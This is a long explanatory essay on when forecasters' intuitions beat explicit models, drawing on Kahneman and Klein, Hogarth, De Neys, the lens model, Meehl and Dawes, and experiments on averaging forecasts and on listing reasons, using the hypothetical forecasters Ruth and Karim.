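Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can develop trustworthy intuitions only if two conditions are met. The environment must have regular cues, meaning stable relationships between what people can observe and what happens next, and people must have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The first condition can be met even when outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, good players reliably find better bets even though they lose many hands. Picking individual shares doesn't meet it, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

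Feedback can also be misleading even when it is quick and clear. The psychologist Robin Hogarth gives the example of a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was known for spotting typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. He felt patients' tongues before predicting typhoid, and his predictions were always right because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease. Under the learning rule, each new case would have increased his trust in this method.

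Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if it gives plentiful and accurate feedback, and wicked if it does not. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) define the difference by comparing the setting in which people learn with the one in which they use what they learned. The two settings match in a kind environment, apart from random error, but differ systematically in a wicked one. For example, a personnel manager may see how well people with high test scores do their jobs but never see how the rejected applicants would have done. Those hired may also do well because they get excellent mentors. Random error slows learning, but more cases will eventually overcome it. More cases may not help the manager, because each one is distorted in the same way.

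Routine weather forecasting meets both conditions. Hogarth uses the meteorologist as his example of someone in a kind environment, according to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). A forecaster who gives a chance of rain for tomorrow finds out tomorrow whether it rained, and the forecast doesn't affect the rain. But Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. One likely reason is that hail is rarer, so they get less practice with it.

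Predicting games is similar, since the results are quick and public and the same teams meet again. But other judgements in sport can go wrong despite long experience. Kahneman and Klein cite Michael Lewis's *Moneyball*, in which baseball scouts give too much weight to a player's looks. A scout may be in the same position as the personnel manager, because nobody learns much about how rejected players would have performed for the club.

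Geopolitics is the hardest of the three. Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political forecasting as practically impossible, because in an earlier study by Tetlock highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. They point out that the 20th century would have been very different, in ways nobody can specify, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

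Their article appeared two years before the Good Judgment Project began, and the project's questions typically stayed open for months rather than decades. The superforecasters' scores are evidence that politics has usable cues over such periods. A month before the deadline, their scores (lower is better) were about half of what someone would have scored by always giving the true base rate. Nobody could do that consistently without such cues. The lasting differences between the project's forecasters are weaker evidence, because a steady guesser would keep beating an erratic one even at predicting coin flips.

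Those signs are harder to learn from the news, because newspapers keep covering troubled governments that collapse but stop covering those that quietly recover. Someone who learned from this coverage would expect too many governments to fall, which fits the bias towards change in untrained forecasters. Forecasts can also affect events. If a warning of collapse leads the coalition partners to resume talks, the person who gave it will seem to have been wrong and may learn to ignore a good cue.

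### Where political intuition could come from

The basketball students saw each result immediately, but forecasters in the Good Judgment Project attempted about 60 questions a year and waited months for many of the answers. If one question in 20 involves a coalition that has lost a partner, a forecaster sees three such cases a year. At a learning rate of 0.02, it would then take more than a decade to correct half of a mistaken weight. Karim can't have learned many specific political patterns this way.

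He could more easily have learned cues that appear in almost every question, such as how much time is left, whether anyone has to act before the deadline, and whether the first formal step has been taken. He gets some practice with these on every question, which would help explain why people who forecast well about one region tend to forecast well about others.

Some feedback also arrives sooner. A forecaster who expects a minister to resign this week soon finds out whether that was right, even if the question about the government stays open until June. But Kahneman and Klein warn that success at short-term judgements can make people overconfident in their long-term ones. Intelligence analysts and finance professionals are at risk of this because they get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements and very little on their long-term ones.

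People can also learn from cases they never lived through. The fire commanders had imagined and talked about many more fires than they had fought. A political forecaster can read about past coalitions, though histories, like newspapers, may over-represent dramatic collapses. Hogarth and colleagues recommend creating kind environments artificially. In earlier work, Hogarth and Soyer showed people the simulated outcomes of a random process one after another, and they then answered quite accurately probability problems that most people get wrong. Whoever builds such a simulation must already know the probabilities, and for coalitions, unlike dice, these are very hard to work out.

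Karim may also be drawing on ordinary life. Anyone can hear tension or fatigue in a familiar voice, and he has spent decades watching people under strain. His sense that the prime minister "looks finished" could accurately describe the man's condition. But Karim has had far less practice at predicting whether an exhausted prime minister will lose power by June. Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for being skilled at one task and unskilled at a neighbouring one. They add that people often can't tell where their skill ends, because a baseless intuition feels just like a sound one.

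### Good reasoning that becomes automatic

Another possible explanation is that able people have reasoned correctly so often that the right answer now comes to them without effort. This would require experience with far fewer political cases. Psychologists traditionally thought that people first have a tempting wrong intuition, which careful thinkers then correct. The psychologist Wim De Neys and his colleagues tested this by asking people for two answers to the same problem.

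In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) used problems like this one: a study contains 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and a person drawn at random from it is strong. Is this person more likely to be an engineer or a boxer? "Strong" suggests a boxer, but engineers outnumber boxers by 199 to 1, so a boxer is more likely only if strong people are more than 199 times as common among boxers as among engineers. Bago and De Neys also used arguments with believable conclusions that didn't follow from the premises, or unbelievable ones that did.

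Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the problem again and took as long as they liked. To keep people from reasoning before their first answer, the researchers ran four versions of the experiment, with 419 people in all. In the first, they only told people to be quick. In the second, they set a deadline of three seconds, about how long a separate group took just to read a problem and click on an answer. In the third, they had people hold a pattern of four dots in memory while answering, and in the fourth they combined the deadline with the memory task.

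Even with unlimited time, only 40% of final answers were correct on the problems about groups and 48% on the arguments. But when the final answer was correct, the first answer had already been correct 75% of the time on the group problems and 88% of the time on the arguments. Neither the deadline nor the dots made these correct first answers less common. Lucky guesses can't explain the pattern, because over 90% of first answers were right when the numbers and the stereotype pointed to the same group.

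More able people tended to get the first answer right. *The smart intuitor* (Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, 2020) found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with giving a correct first answer and at only 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues, 2018) asked 224 people to answer some problems using the statistics and others using the stereotype. When the two conflicted, less able people did worse at following the statistics, while more able people did worse at following the stereotype because the statistics interfered, even under a strict deadline.

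These results show that able people have better first answers, but not how they came to have them. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) tried to improve people's first answers through training. They used a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants read two or three short explanations of such puzzles, then gave first answers to new ones within eight seconds while remembering a pattern. The share of correct first answers rose by 30 percentage points in one study and 46 in another, compared with 12 and 6 in groups that had no explanation. The improvement lasted for at least two months.

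Repetition without explanation seems to help much less. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave people 50 standard and control versions of the puzzle, and Boissin and colleagues report that only a handful worked out the solution for themselves. People apparently understood the puzzle before they became quick at it. Research on teenagers suggests the same order. Petrova (2026), in *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school*, describes a study in which pupils relied heavily on slow thinking to solve logical puzzles until their correct intuitions matured.

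### From puzzles to forecasts

Unlike a puzzle, a forecasting question doesn't contain everything needed to answer it. The puzzle about engineers and boxers gives the base rate, whereas Ruth had to work out her own. Forecasters also need knowledge that quick logic can't supply, such as which resignations matter. The skill most likely to carry over from puzzles to forecasting is handling probabilities, such as keeping a base rate in mind when a vivid detail points the other way.

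Even among puzzles, results depend on difficulty. *Intuition and Deliberation in Fluid Intelligence Tests* reports two studies with abstract pattern problems, in which people reached most of their correct answers by correcting a first attempt. Just over 20% of successful reasoners were consistently right on their first attempt. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* describes researchers' objections to parts of the wider evidence for logical intuitions, namely that the wording of the problems may explain some results and that some people who answer wrongly have misunderstood the question. Forecasting questions are surely closer to hard puzzles than to easy ones. Intelligence was only weakly related to accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, so fast reasoning is unlikely to explain all of Karim's advantage.

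Knowledge matters for quick answers too. Hendrick's *Rethinking Fast and Slow* describes experiments by Beucler and De Neys in which people had to find a word that links three others, such as "bank" for river, note and account. About 70% of those who ended with the right word had found it at their first attempt, when they were under time pressure and also doing a memory task. People whose knowledge of words was more densely interconnected did better at this first attempt. Perhaps a good political forecaster has similarly well-connected knowledge of governments, though the experiments didn't test whether teaching can produce such connections.

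The two explanations make different predictions about Karim. If his quick judgements are reasoning that has become automatic, he should often be able to reconstruct that reasoning when asked. In one of Boissin and colleagues' studies, 22 of the 32 trained people who solved the last puzzle could correctly justify their answer. If he learned his cues from outcomes, he may at first be unable to explain his judgements, like the experienced nurses Kahneman and Klein describe, who could detect infections in newborn babies before blood tests did. His advantage should also shrink more on unfamiliar subjects if it comes from particular cues than if it comes from reasoning. A researcher could check by asking him questions on familiar and unfamiliar subjects, giving him ten seconds to answer each while he remembers a pattern of dots, and scoring his first answers.

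Some forecasters believe that slow, deliberate work improves their later quick judgements. Linch (2020), in *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*, argues that much good thinking consists of using deliberate thought to train one's intuitions. The learning rule suggests how this could work when outcomes are slow to arrive. Suppose Karim's first impression is 60%, and an evening's research brings him down to 40%. He can treat 40% as the outcome and adjust his cue weights that night instead of waiting for June. At a learning rate of 0.1, each weight would fall by 0.02. He could learn this way from every question he studied, but how well he learned would depend on the quality of his research.

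Linch supports this view with personal experience and a psychological study similar to those above, so this adds little independent evidence. Linch also warns against relying on such quick forecasts. People would ask for a forecast, hear something like "I dunno, 10%?", and treat it as a fully informed prediction. Linch thinks a reasonable person who has spent ten times as long on the question should trust their own judgement much more than the quick forecast.

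## When an intuitive forecaster beats an explicit model, and when the model wins

Ruth has spent longer on the coalition question than Karim, and anyone can check her reasoning. Psychologists have compared people like Karim with formulas like Ruth's since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually won. People have done better when they noticed something the formula left out.

### The lens model

Karim has to judge the outcome from cues, such as a lost coalition partner or a cancelled interview. The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared this to seeing an object through a lens. In his lens model, the cues have one relationship with the outcome and another with the judge's forecast. A researcher can use one linear model to predict the outcomes from the cues and another to predict Karim's forecasts. Each model multiplies every cue by a weight and adds up the results.

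The lens model equation, which Tucker formulated in 1964, uses the two models to break down the judge's accuracy:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, define the terms, which are all correlations:

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the forecasts and the outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues.
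- Rs is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judge's forecasts and the weighted sum that fits those forecasts best.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two linear models. It is high when the judge weights the cues roughly as they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the parts of the outcomes and of the forecasts that the linear models fail to predict.

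C measures the valid judgement that a linear model of the judge misses. It is positive if Karim tends to be gloomier than the linear model of his judgements predicts in the cases where governments fall more often than the cues imply. He might be using a cue that the researcher left out, or combining cues in a way that a weighted sum can't reproduce. For example, a resignation may matter only when a budget vote is near.

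C is only a rough measure of tacit skill. Karim might have no idea how he weights the cues, like the students who learned to predict basketball games, and that part of his skill would show up in G instead. A tip from a friend in the ministry would raise C, even though he could easily tell Ruth about it. Noise in his forecasts lowers C. If C is 0.2 and half of the leftover variation in his forecasts is noise, the other half correlates at about 0.28 with the leftover part of the outcomes.

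The equation also doesn't measure calibration. If Karim made all his forecasts 20 points too high, r would stay the same but his Brier score would get worse.

### How a copy can beat the original

Suppose a researcher studies Karim's forecasts for several hundred governments and finds that Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.7, G = 0.9 and C = 0.2. The first term of the equation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 and the second is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.714 = 0.086, so Karim's accuracy is about 0.59.

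Now the researcher replaces Karim with the linear model of his forecasts. The model applies his weights with perfect consistency, so Rs becomes 1 and the second term disappears. Its accuracy is G·Re = 0.72. The model is more accurate than Karim, even though the researcher gave it no data on how any government fared. Removing his inconsistency raises accuracy by more than losing whatever insight C measures lowers it.

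Karim would win only if C exceeded (0.72 − 0.504) / (0.6 × 0.714), or about 0.50. In general, the judge beats the model when

C > [G·Re / √(1 − Re²)] × √[(1 − Rs) / (1 + Rs)]

The table shows how the requirement changes when G stays at 0.9.

| Situation | C that Karim needs |
|---|---|
| The example above (Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.7) | 0.50 |
| Karim is more consistent (Rs = 0.9) | 0.28 |
| The cues predict less (Re = 0.5) | 0.22 |
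| Both | 0.12 |

A steady judge working with weak cues therefore needs only a little extra insight to beat the model. Politics probably offers weaker cues than the example assumes, which helps Karim. But much of what the cues fail to predict may be impossible to foresee, which would make even a modest C hard to reach.

### Models of judges against the judges

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared 29 clinical psychologists with models of their own judgements. The psychologists had judged whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic from the patient's scores on 11 scales of a personality test. The typical clinician's judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses, and the typical model of a clinician reached 0.31. The models also did better on patients whose scores Goldberg had not used to build them. The task should have suited experts, because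 psychologists believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than any sum of them.

The clinicians had some insight that their models lacked. Their C averaged 0.08, but they needed about 0.13 to beat those models. When Goldberg averaged the 29 clinicians' judgements of each patient, much of their noise cancelled out. C rose to 0.13, and the C needed to beat the model fell to about 0.09. The averaged judgement scored 0.35, narrowly beating its own model's 0.33. A simple formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two others scored 0.44, better than the best clinician's 0.39.

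*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that 26 of Goldberg's 29 models beat their clinicians. In a University of Illinois study, psychology students predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, and every judge's model did better than the judge. Dawes knew of only one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for their models. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had extreme values, and found that 72% of the new models beat their loan officers, so a judge may win only because the model is badly built.

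Karelaia and Hogarth pooled almost 320,000 judgements from 259 tasks in 78 papers (the published *Determinants of linear judgment*, 2008, counts 249 tasks). The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of linear models of those judges was 0.64. C, the correlation between what a linear model of the judge and a linear model of the outcome each leave unexplained, averaged only 0.05.

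The results for experts are more favourable to Karim. Their C averaged 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, and their models' average advantage was only 0.01, compared with 0.11 for novices. The models' advantage was also smaller when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves instead of receiving them as numbers. However, only 27 of the tasks involved experts, and an average near zero could combine clear wins for the experts on some tasks with clear losses on others.

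The overall C is low partly because, in many laboratory tasks, the experimenter generates the outcomes from a weighted sum of the cues, so a judge has nothing else to discover. Many of these papers didn't report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which draws on 31 studies, adds that earlier reviews didn't correct properly for measurement error and so may have misjudged how much the results vary.

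### Meehl's comparison

A model of a judge only reproduces the judge's weights. If a researcher has records of past outcomes, fitting the weights to those usually works better. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed roughly 20 studies that compared such formulas with clinicians, and the formulas did at least as well in practically all of them. Dawes searched the later literature and found no study in which clinicians did better when both sides used the same information in a form that could go into a formula.

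Dawes argues that models win because people are good at choosing and reading cues but bad at combining them. In one study, expert doctors rated several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. They then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

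Even a formula that gives every factor equal weight can work. Dawes tried to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate their graduate students, using test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college. Weighting the three equally produced a correlation of 0.48 with the professors' ratings. Weights fitted to some students and tested on others produced 0.38, and the admissions committee's ratings only 0.19. The comparison is unfair to the committee, because Dawes had usable committee ratings for only 23 students, all of whom it had admitted, so applicants it had rightly rejected could not raise its correlation.

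Fitted weights are unreliable when there are few cases. Dawes suggests they need at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before they beat equal weights. If Ruth could find 60 comparable coalitions, she could fit three or four weights at most. She might do better to count the warning signs and check how often coalitions with that many had fallen.

These studies weaken the claim that nobody could state Karim's method. In many tasks, a researcher has written down a procedure at least as accurate as the expert, without using the expert's explanations. But the experts in most of these studies received their cues on paper. Karim has to decide for himself that a missing interview is worth noticing, and a formula can't weight a cue that nobody has recorded. The Hodgkin's study suggests that Karim could rate from 1 to 10 how exhausted the prime minister looks, and a formula could combine his rating with the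 other cues.

### What models leave out

Meehl himself described the standard exception. Suppose a statistical model predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the model. Researchers now use the term "broken-leg cue" for rare but decisive information that a model lacks.

Managers seem to have plenty of such information. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Blattberg and Hoch compared managers' forecasts with simple statistical models in five business settings. A combination of the two always beat either one alone. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, a 16% improvement. Feddersen (2024) reports in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* that the managers' forecasts explained about 25% of the variation that the models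 missed.

This figure can be compared with C, because C squared is the share of the outcomes' leftover variance that the judge's leftover judgement explains. A share of 25% means a C of 0.5, about what Karim needed in the worked example. The experts' average C of 0.17 means a share of only 3%. One likely reason for the difference is that managers hear about promotions, shortages and competitors' plans that never reach the database. If so, much of their "intuition" is ordinary knowledge that someone could write down.

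Economic forecasters also seem to improve on their models. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares models' mechanical forecasts with the versions economists had adjusted by judgement. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions.

Feddersen reviews studies of a British healthcare company whose managers were good at spotting which statistical forecasts needed revision. Their large changes helped more often than their small ones. At a British pharmaceutical company, large downward adjustments improved the forecasts, while upward adjustments, especially small ones, made them worse on average. Managers may make large changes because they know something specific, and small ones only because they want to contribute or see a pattern in random variation.

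People can also mistake ordinary news for a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies overriding a model. Hickman describes a question on INFER, a forecasting platform used by the US government, about whether Myanmar would hold national elections by the end of 2023. In February the ruling junta published new election rules and announced plans to test voting machines. The crowd's forecast rose from 35% to 58% within a month, but by December it was close to zero. Some forecasters probably counted the news twice, because their first estimates already allowed for news of this kind.

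Deep knowledge doesn't protect people from this sort of mistake. Marc Koehler, a former US diplomat who had worked on China for years, became a superforecaster in the Good Judgment Project. He told Hickman that he did badly on questions about China and much better on questions about Africa, where he had never worked. He caught up on China only after "some serious de-biasing work". Hickman attributes his problem to experts' tendency to dismiss news too easily when it contradicts their detailed picture of a subject. This is one person's story, but it illustrates how an expert can have a lot of information that no model includes and still have a C near zero.

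### Testing for knowledge that a model lacks

Karim has a better record than Ruth's model, but comparing their records can't prove whether he knows anything the model leaves out. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) designed a test for such knowledge that doesn't depend on whose record is better. They used it on emergency-room doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients with bleeding in the gut.

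Hospitals already have a checklist for these patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine items, such as pulse and blood pressure, into a number. Doctors made the right decision for 55% of patients, because they admitted many who turned out not to need it. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 was right for 60%. This rule identified 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with 99% for the doctors.

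For the test, the researchers find pairs of patients who are identical on all nine items. Any formula that uses only those items gives both patients in a pair the same result, so it can't identify which of them is in danger. The researchers then swap the doctors' two decisions in a random selection of pairs, count the errors, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine items, their real decisions should be no better than the shuffled ones.

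In 44 of 1,000 identical pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. Swapping the decisions in these pairs would have changed the number of errors. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44. The chance of doing that well by guessing is less than one in a billion.

One weakness is that "bad outcomes" included urgent treatment in hospital, which patients are more likely to receive once admitted. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decides on that treatment, and that they also counted discharged patients who had to return within 30 days. A more important limit for the study of tacit skill is that the doctors may simply have asked whether patients were taking blood-thinning drugs. The score doesn't include that question, but a hospital could easily add it to the checklist.

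The same test would work on Ruth and Karim. A researcher would pair up questions to which Ruth's model gives the same probability, shuffle Karim's forecasts within the pairs many times, and calculate his Brier score each time. If his real score beat nearly all the shuffled ones, he would have information that her model lacks. The researcher could then ask whether he can say what it is.

Later work comes closer to isolating a skill. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists were no better on average, but they did better on the 148 patients whom all eight algorithms diagnosed with a collapsed lung. One radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the healthy patients in this group while still catching 84% of those with the condition.

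The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage must have come from how they read the image, not from extra facts about the patients. The size of that advantage is less certain. The study used the algorithms' yes-or-no answers, and finer scores might have separated some of the 148 patients. It also took the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct diagnosis, which could favour human readers who share the same habits.

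Extra knowledge may also improve a forecast without changing the decision. Suppose an investor will sell the country's bonds if the chance of a collapse is above 50%. Ruth's model gives 20%, and Karim's information justifies raising it to 30%. The investor keeps the bonds either way. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of consulting an expert equals the average gain from the occasions when the expert's information changes the best action. They tested this on cases where radiologists' readings clearly improved an algorithm's predictions. When the harm from mistakes justified treatment only above a probability of five in six, 97% of the cases where radiologist and algorithm disagreed most had no effect on the best decision. When the threshold was one half, 11% of those cases had no effect.

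### How decompositions go wrong

Most of the models in these studies were built from numerical cues and many past cases. Political forecasters often have neither, so they build a different kind of explicit model, called a decomposition. They split a question into parts, estimate each part by judgement, and combine the estimates by arithmetic. The arithmetic is reliable, but forecasters still rely on intuition to choose the parts and estimate them.

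Hickman describes a decomposition that failed. In September 2022 she forecast whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed ways he might lose the post, such as dying, retiring, being deposed or taking a different title, and it was easy to think of more. She gave each a small probability and calculated a 72% chance that none would happen. The crowd's forecast was 94%, and Xi kept the post.

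The main trouble is that people can't judge very small probabilities precisely. Suppose a forecaster lists 20 ways for a leader to fall. If each has a 1.6% chance and they are independent, the leader's chance of surviving is 0.984²⁰, or about 72%. If each has a 0.3% chance, it is about 94%. Few people can feel the difference between 1.6% and 0.3%, but here it changes the forecast by 22 percentage points. A longer list makes the problem worse, because every new item adds a little risk to the total, even if the true risk is negligible.

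The opposite problem arises when a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all happen. Hickman's group, Samotsvety, used several decompositions to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Hickman got 16.1% with a six-step model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and 1.7% with a model by her colleague Jonathan Mann, which is based on whether AI will have the motive, the means and the opportunity. Both models seemed plausible to her and she supplied the numbers for both, so the almost tenfold gap shows how much an estimate depends on the way the forecaster divides the question.

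Small errors also multiply along a chain. If a forecaster underestimates the probability of each of six steps by a tenth, the final answer is 0.9⁶, or 53%, of what it should be. The forecaster Eli Lifland also objects that Carlsmith's model gives disaster only one route, which any failed step blocks. Someone who began by listing the things that must go right for humanity to be safe might get a much higher probability of disaster.

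A decomposition can therefore make an unreliable forecast look rigorous. When Ruth adds ten points to her base rate for the loss of a junior partner, that adjustment is as much a hunch as Karim's 60%, but she has shown where the hunch is, so someone else can challenge it.

Hickman still recommends building models. She argues that forecasters train their intuition by splitting up questions and putting numbers on the parts, and that a good decomposition can keep biases in check. She advises forecasters to try several models, average them with more weight on those that make most sense, "and then go with your gut". If a model gives 10% and that feels too high, she thinks the forecaster should take the feeling seriously.

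There is a good case for the first half of this advice, because averaging several decompositions cancels some of the error in each, and a large gap between them is a reason to distrust them all. The final step is riskier because it reintroduces the forecaster's inconsistency. Feddersen tested something similar by asking people to adjust forecasts of Walmart's sales. Some could see how the computer had built each forecast from a trend, weekly and yearly cycles, and special events, and they made fewer harmful changes. Others could also adjust each component, and their changes varied widely and did the most damage overall. The participants were online workers with little training, so experienced forecasters might do better.

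Karim could find out whether his intuition improves on a model by recording the model's forecast and his own final forecast for every question. After a few hundred questions, he could compare their Brier scores. He could also check whether his large changes to the model's forecasts helped and his small ones hurt, as they did in the British companies.

### Choosing between Ruth and Karim, or averaging them

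Ruth and Karim don't have to settle which of them is right. If both are unbiased and their errors have the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

If two forecasters' errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the average of their forecasts has 75% of the error variance of either forecast alone. The errors partly cancel because the forecasters don't always miss in the same direction. If the correlation were 1, averaging wouldn't reduce the error variance.

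Averaging can help even when one forecaster is worse. The last column of the table shows how much larger the worse forecaster's error variance can be before the average does worse than the better forecaster alone.

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average, if both are equally good | Largest ratio at which averaging still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 1.2 |

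Two people forecasting the same political events will usually have highly correlated errors, since the same surprises catch them both. Fortunately, Ruth and Karim don't need to estimate the correlation, because an exact rule connects their Brier scores with how much they disagree:

score of the average = average of the two scores − ¼ × average squared disagreement

Suppose that over their 200 shared questions Karim scored 0.16 and Ruth scored 0.18, and that they typically disagreed by 25 points, as they do about the coalition. To get the score for the average of their forecasts, take the average of their scores, 0.17, and subtract a quarter of 0.25², about 0.016. The result is about 0.154, better than Karim alone. If Ruth had scored 0.21, the average forecast would have scored about 0.169, and Karim's forecasts alone would have been better.

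Averaging two forecasters' predictions beats the better forecaster whenever their average squared disagreement is more than twice the gap between their scores. If the gap is 0.02, the two forecasts need to differ by more than 20 points on a typical question, and if it is 0.05, by more than about 32 points.

They could also use unequal weights. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the best weight for a second forecast, which for Ruth works out as

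½ − (Ruth's score − Karim's score) / (2 × average squared disagreement)

When Ruth scores 0.18, this gives her a weight of 34%, and the combination scores about 0.153. A simple average is almost as good at 0.154, and the 34% weight comes from 200 questions that may not be typical. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default here, as they were for Dawes's students. When Ruth scores 0.21, her best weight is 10%, so including her forecast still helps.

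Tiwari and colleagues found that adding weaker forecasts improved stronger ones. They took 4,974 questions that already had forecasts from markets, crowds or statistical models, and added forecasts from four older, openly available language models. The best language model had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts, but combining all the sources improved on the existing forecasts by about 3%. Adding a language model helped roughly half as much when it was given the existing forecast before making its own.

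People also tend to move towards a number they have just heard. The simple average of Ruth's and Karim's forecasts for the coalition is 47.5%, but averaging is most useful if they write down their numbers before they start to argue.

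## Whether thinking longer or giving reasons makes a forecast better

Asking forecasters to explain their estimates may make those estimates worse. Polanyi thought that performers who attend to the separate parts of a skill spoil the performance, and a well-known experiment with basketball fans also suggests that giving reasons can make forecasts worse. But the better forecasters in the Good Judgment Project spent more time thinking about each question.

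### Basketball fans who listed their reasons

Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict the eight round-of-16 games in each of the 1995 and 1996 US men's college tournaments. Tom Adams describes the experiment in the magazine Significance. The researchers told one group to analyse each game and list three reasons for their pick, and the other to go with their gut feelings and avoid drawn-out analysis. The people who gave reasons picked 65.2% of the winners, and those who went by gut picked 70.4%. Backing the betting market's favourite in every game would have picked 78.1%.

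Halberstadt and Levine suggested two explanations. Giving reasons may bring details to mind that distract people from the base rate, which here is how well each team has done in the past. Or experts may have an automatic skill, like riding a bicycle, that analysis disrupts. If the first explanation is right, Karim can safely give reasons as long as he starts from a base rate, as Ruth does. If the second is right, even giving good reasons could make his forecasts worse.

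The gap between the groups is less than one game in 16, and it depended on how often the favourites happened to win. Suppose the groups differed only in how often they backed the favourite. Each switch from an underdog to a favourite gains a correct pick if the favourite wins and loses one if it doesn't, so

difference in accuracy = difference in share of favourites backed × (2f − 1)

where f is the share of favourites that won. With f at 0.781, a gap of 5.2 percentage points means that the gut group backed the favourite about 9 points more often. If half the favourites had lost, the same picks would have produced no gap at all. The experiment is therefore better evidence that listing reasons tempts people to predict upsets than that it damages a skill.

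Adams also describes a study by the psychologist Tina Kiesler and colleagues that fits the first explanation. Fans took a 25-question test of basketball knowledge and picked winners in the tournament. Those with middling knowledge did best, and the most knowledgeable did worst. The reasons they gave showed that they often relied on specific facts when they should have used base rates.

### Strawberry jam and the reasons that come to mind

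The basketball experiment grew out of research on preferences. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than those who just rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices were further from expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

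Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws people's attention to poor criteria, while rating every attribute makes the options look more alike. Rating every attribute could therefore make a forecaster worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, because every government has some strengths and weaknesses, and a long enough list of them makes every case look 50–50.

However, these studies used expert opinion as the standard. A student who disagrees with experts about jam isn't wrong in the way that a forecaster who predicts the wrong winner is. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that changing an attitude after thinking about reasons isn't harmful in itself, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. They still expect harm in many cases, because people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked for reasons, and the reasons they come up with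 may just be the ones that are easy to think of.

This could happen to Karim. If asked to explain his forecast, he can easily mention the lost coalition partner, but he may have no words for whatever makes the prime minister look finished. If he adjusts his forecast to fit his explanation, he will give more weight to the cue that Ruth already uses and less to the one she lacks. Whether his forecast gets worse depends on how good the unnamed cue was. Halberstadt and Wilson (2008), in *Reflections on Conscious Reflection*, likewise conclude that people are right to trust their intuitions only in some circumstances, because irrelevant information can distort an intuition without the person noticing.

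### Betting on the winner or on the score

*The Devil Is in the Specificity* (Yoon, Suk and colleagues, 2013) compares two kinds of bets placed with Korea's largest sports-betting company from 2008 to 2010. Some people bet on whether a team would win or lose, and others bet on the exact score. A score bet also implies a winner, and people who bet on the score picked the right winner less often. The paper's abstract gives the number of bets as 19 billion, but the Association for Psychological Science's press release, *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better*, gives 1.9 billion, which is more plausible.

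Those bettors had chosen their own type of bet. Scientific American's *To Win a Sports Bet, Don't Think Too Much* points out that risk-takers may prefer score bets, and that the higher rewards may encourage people to back unlikely results. The disadvantage of score bets was largest in games the favourite won, as we would expect if score bettors backed more underdogs.

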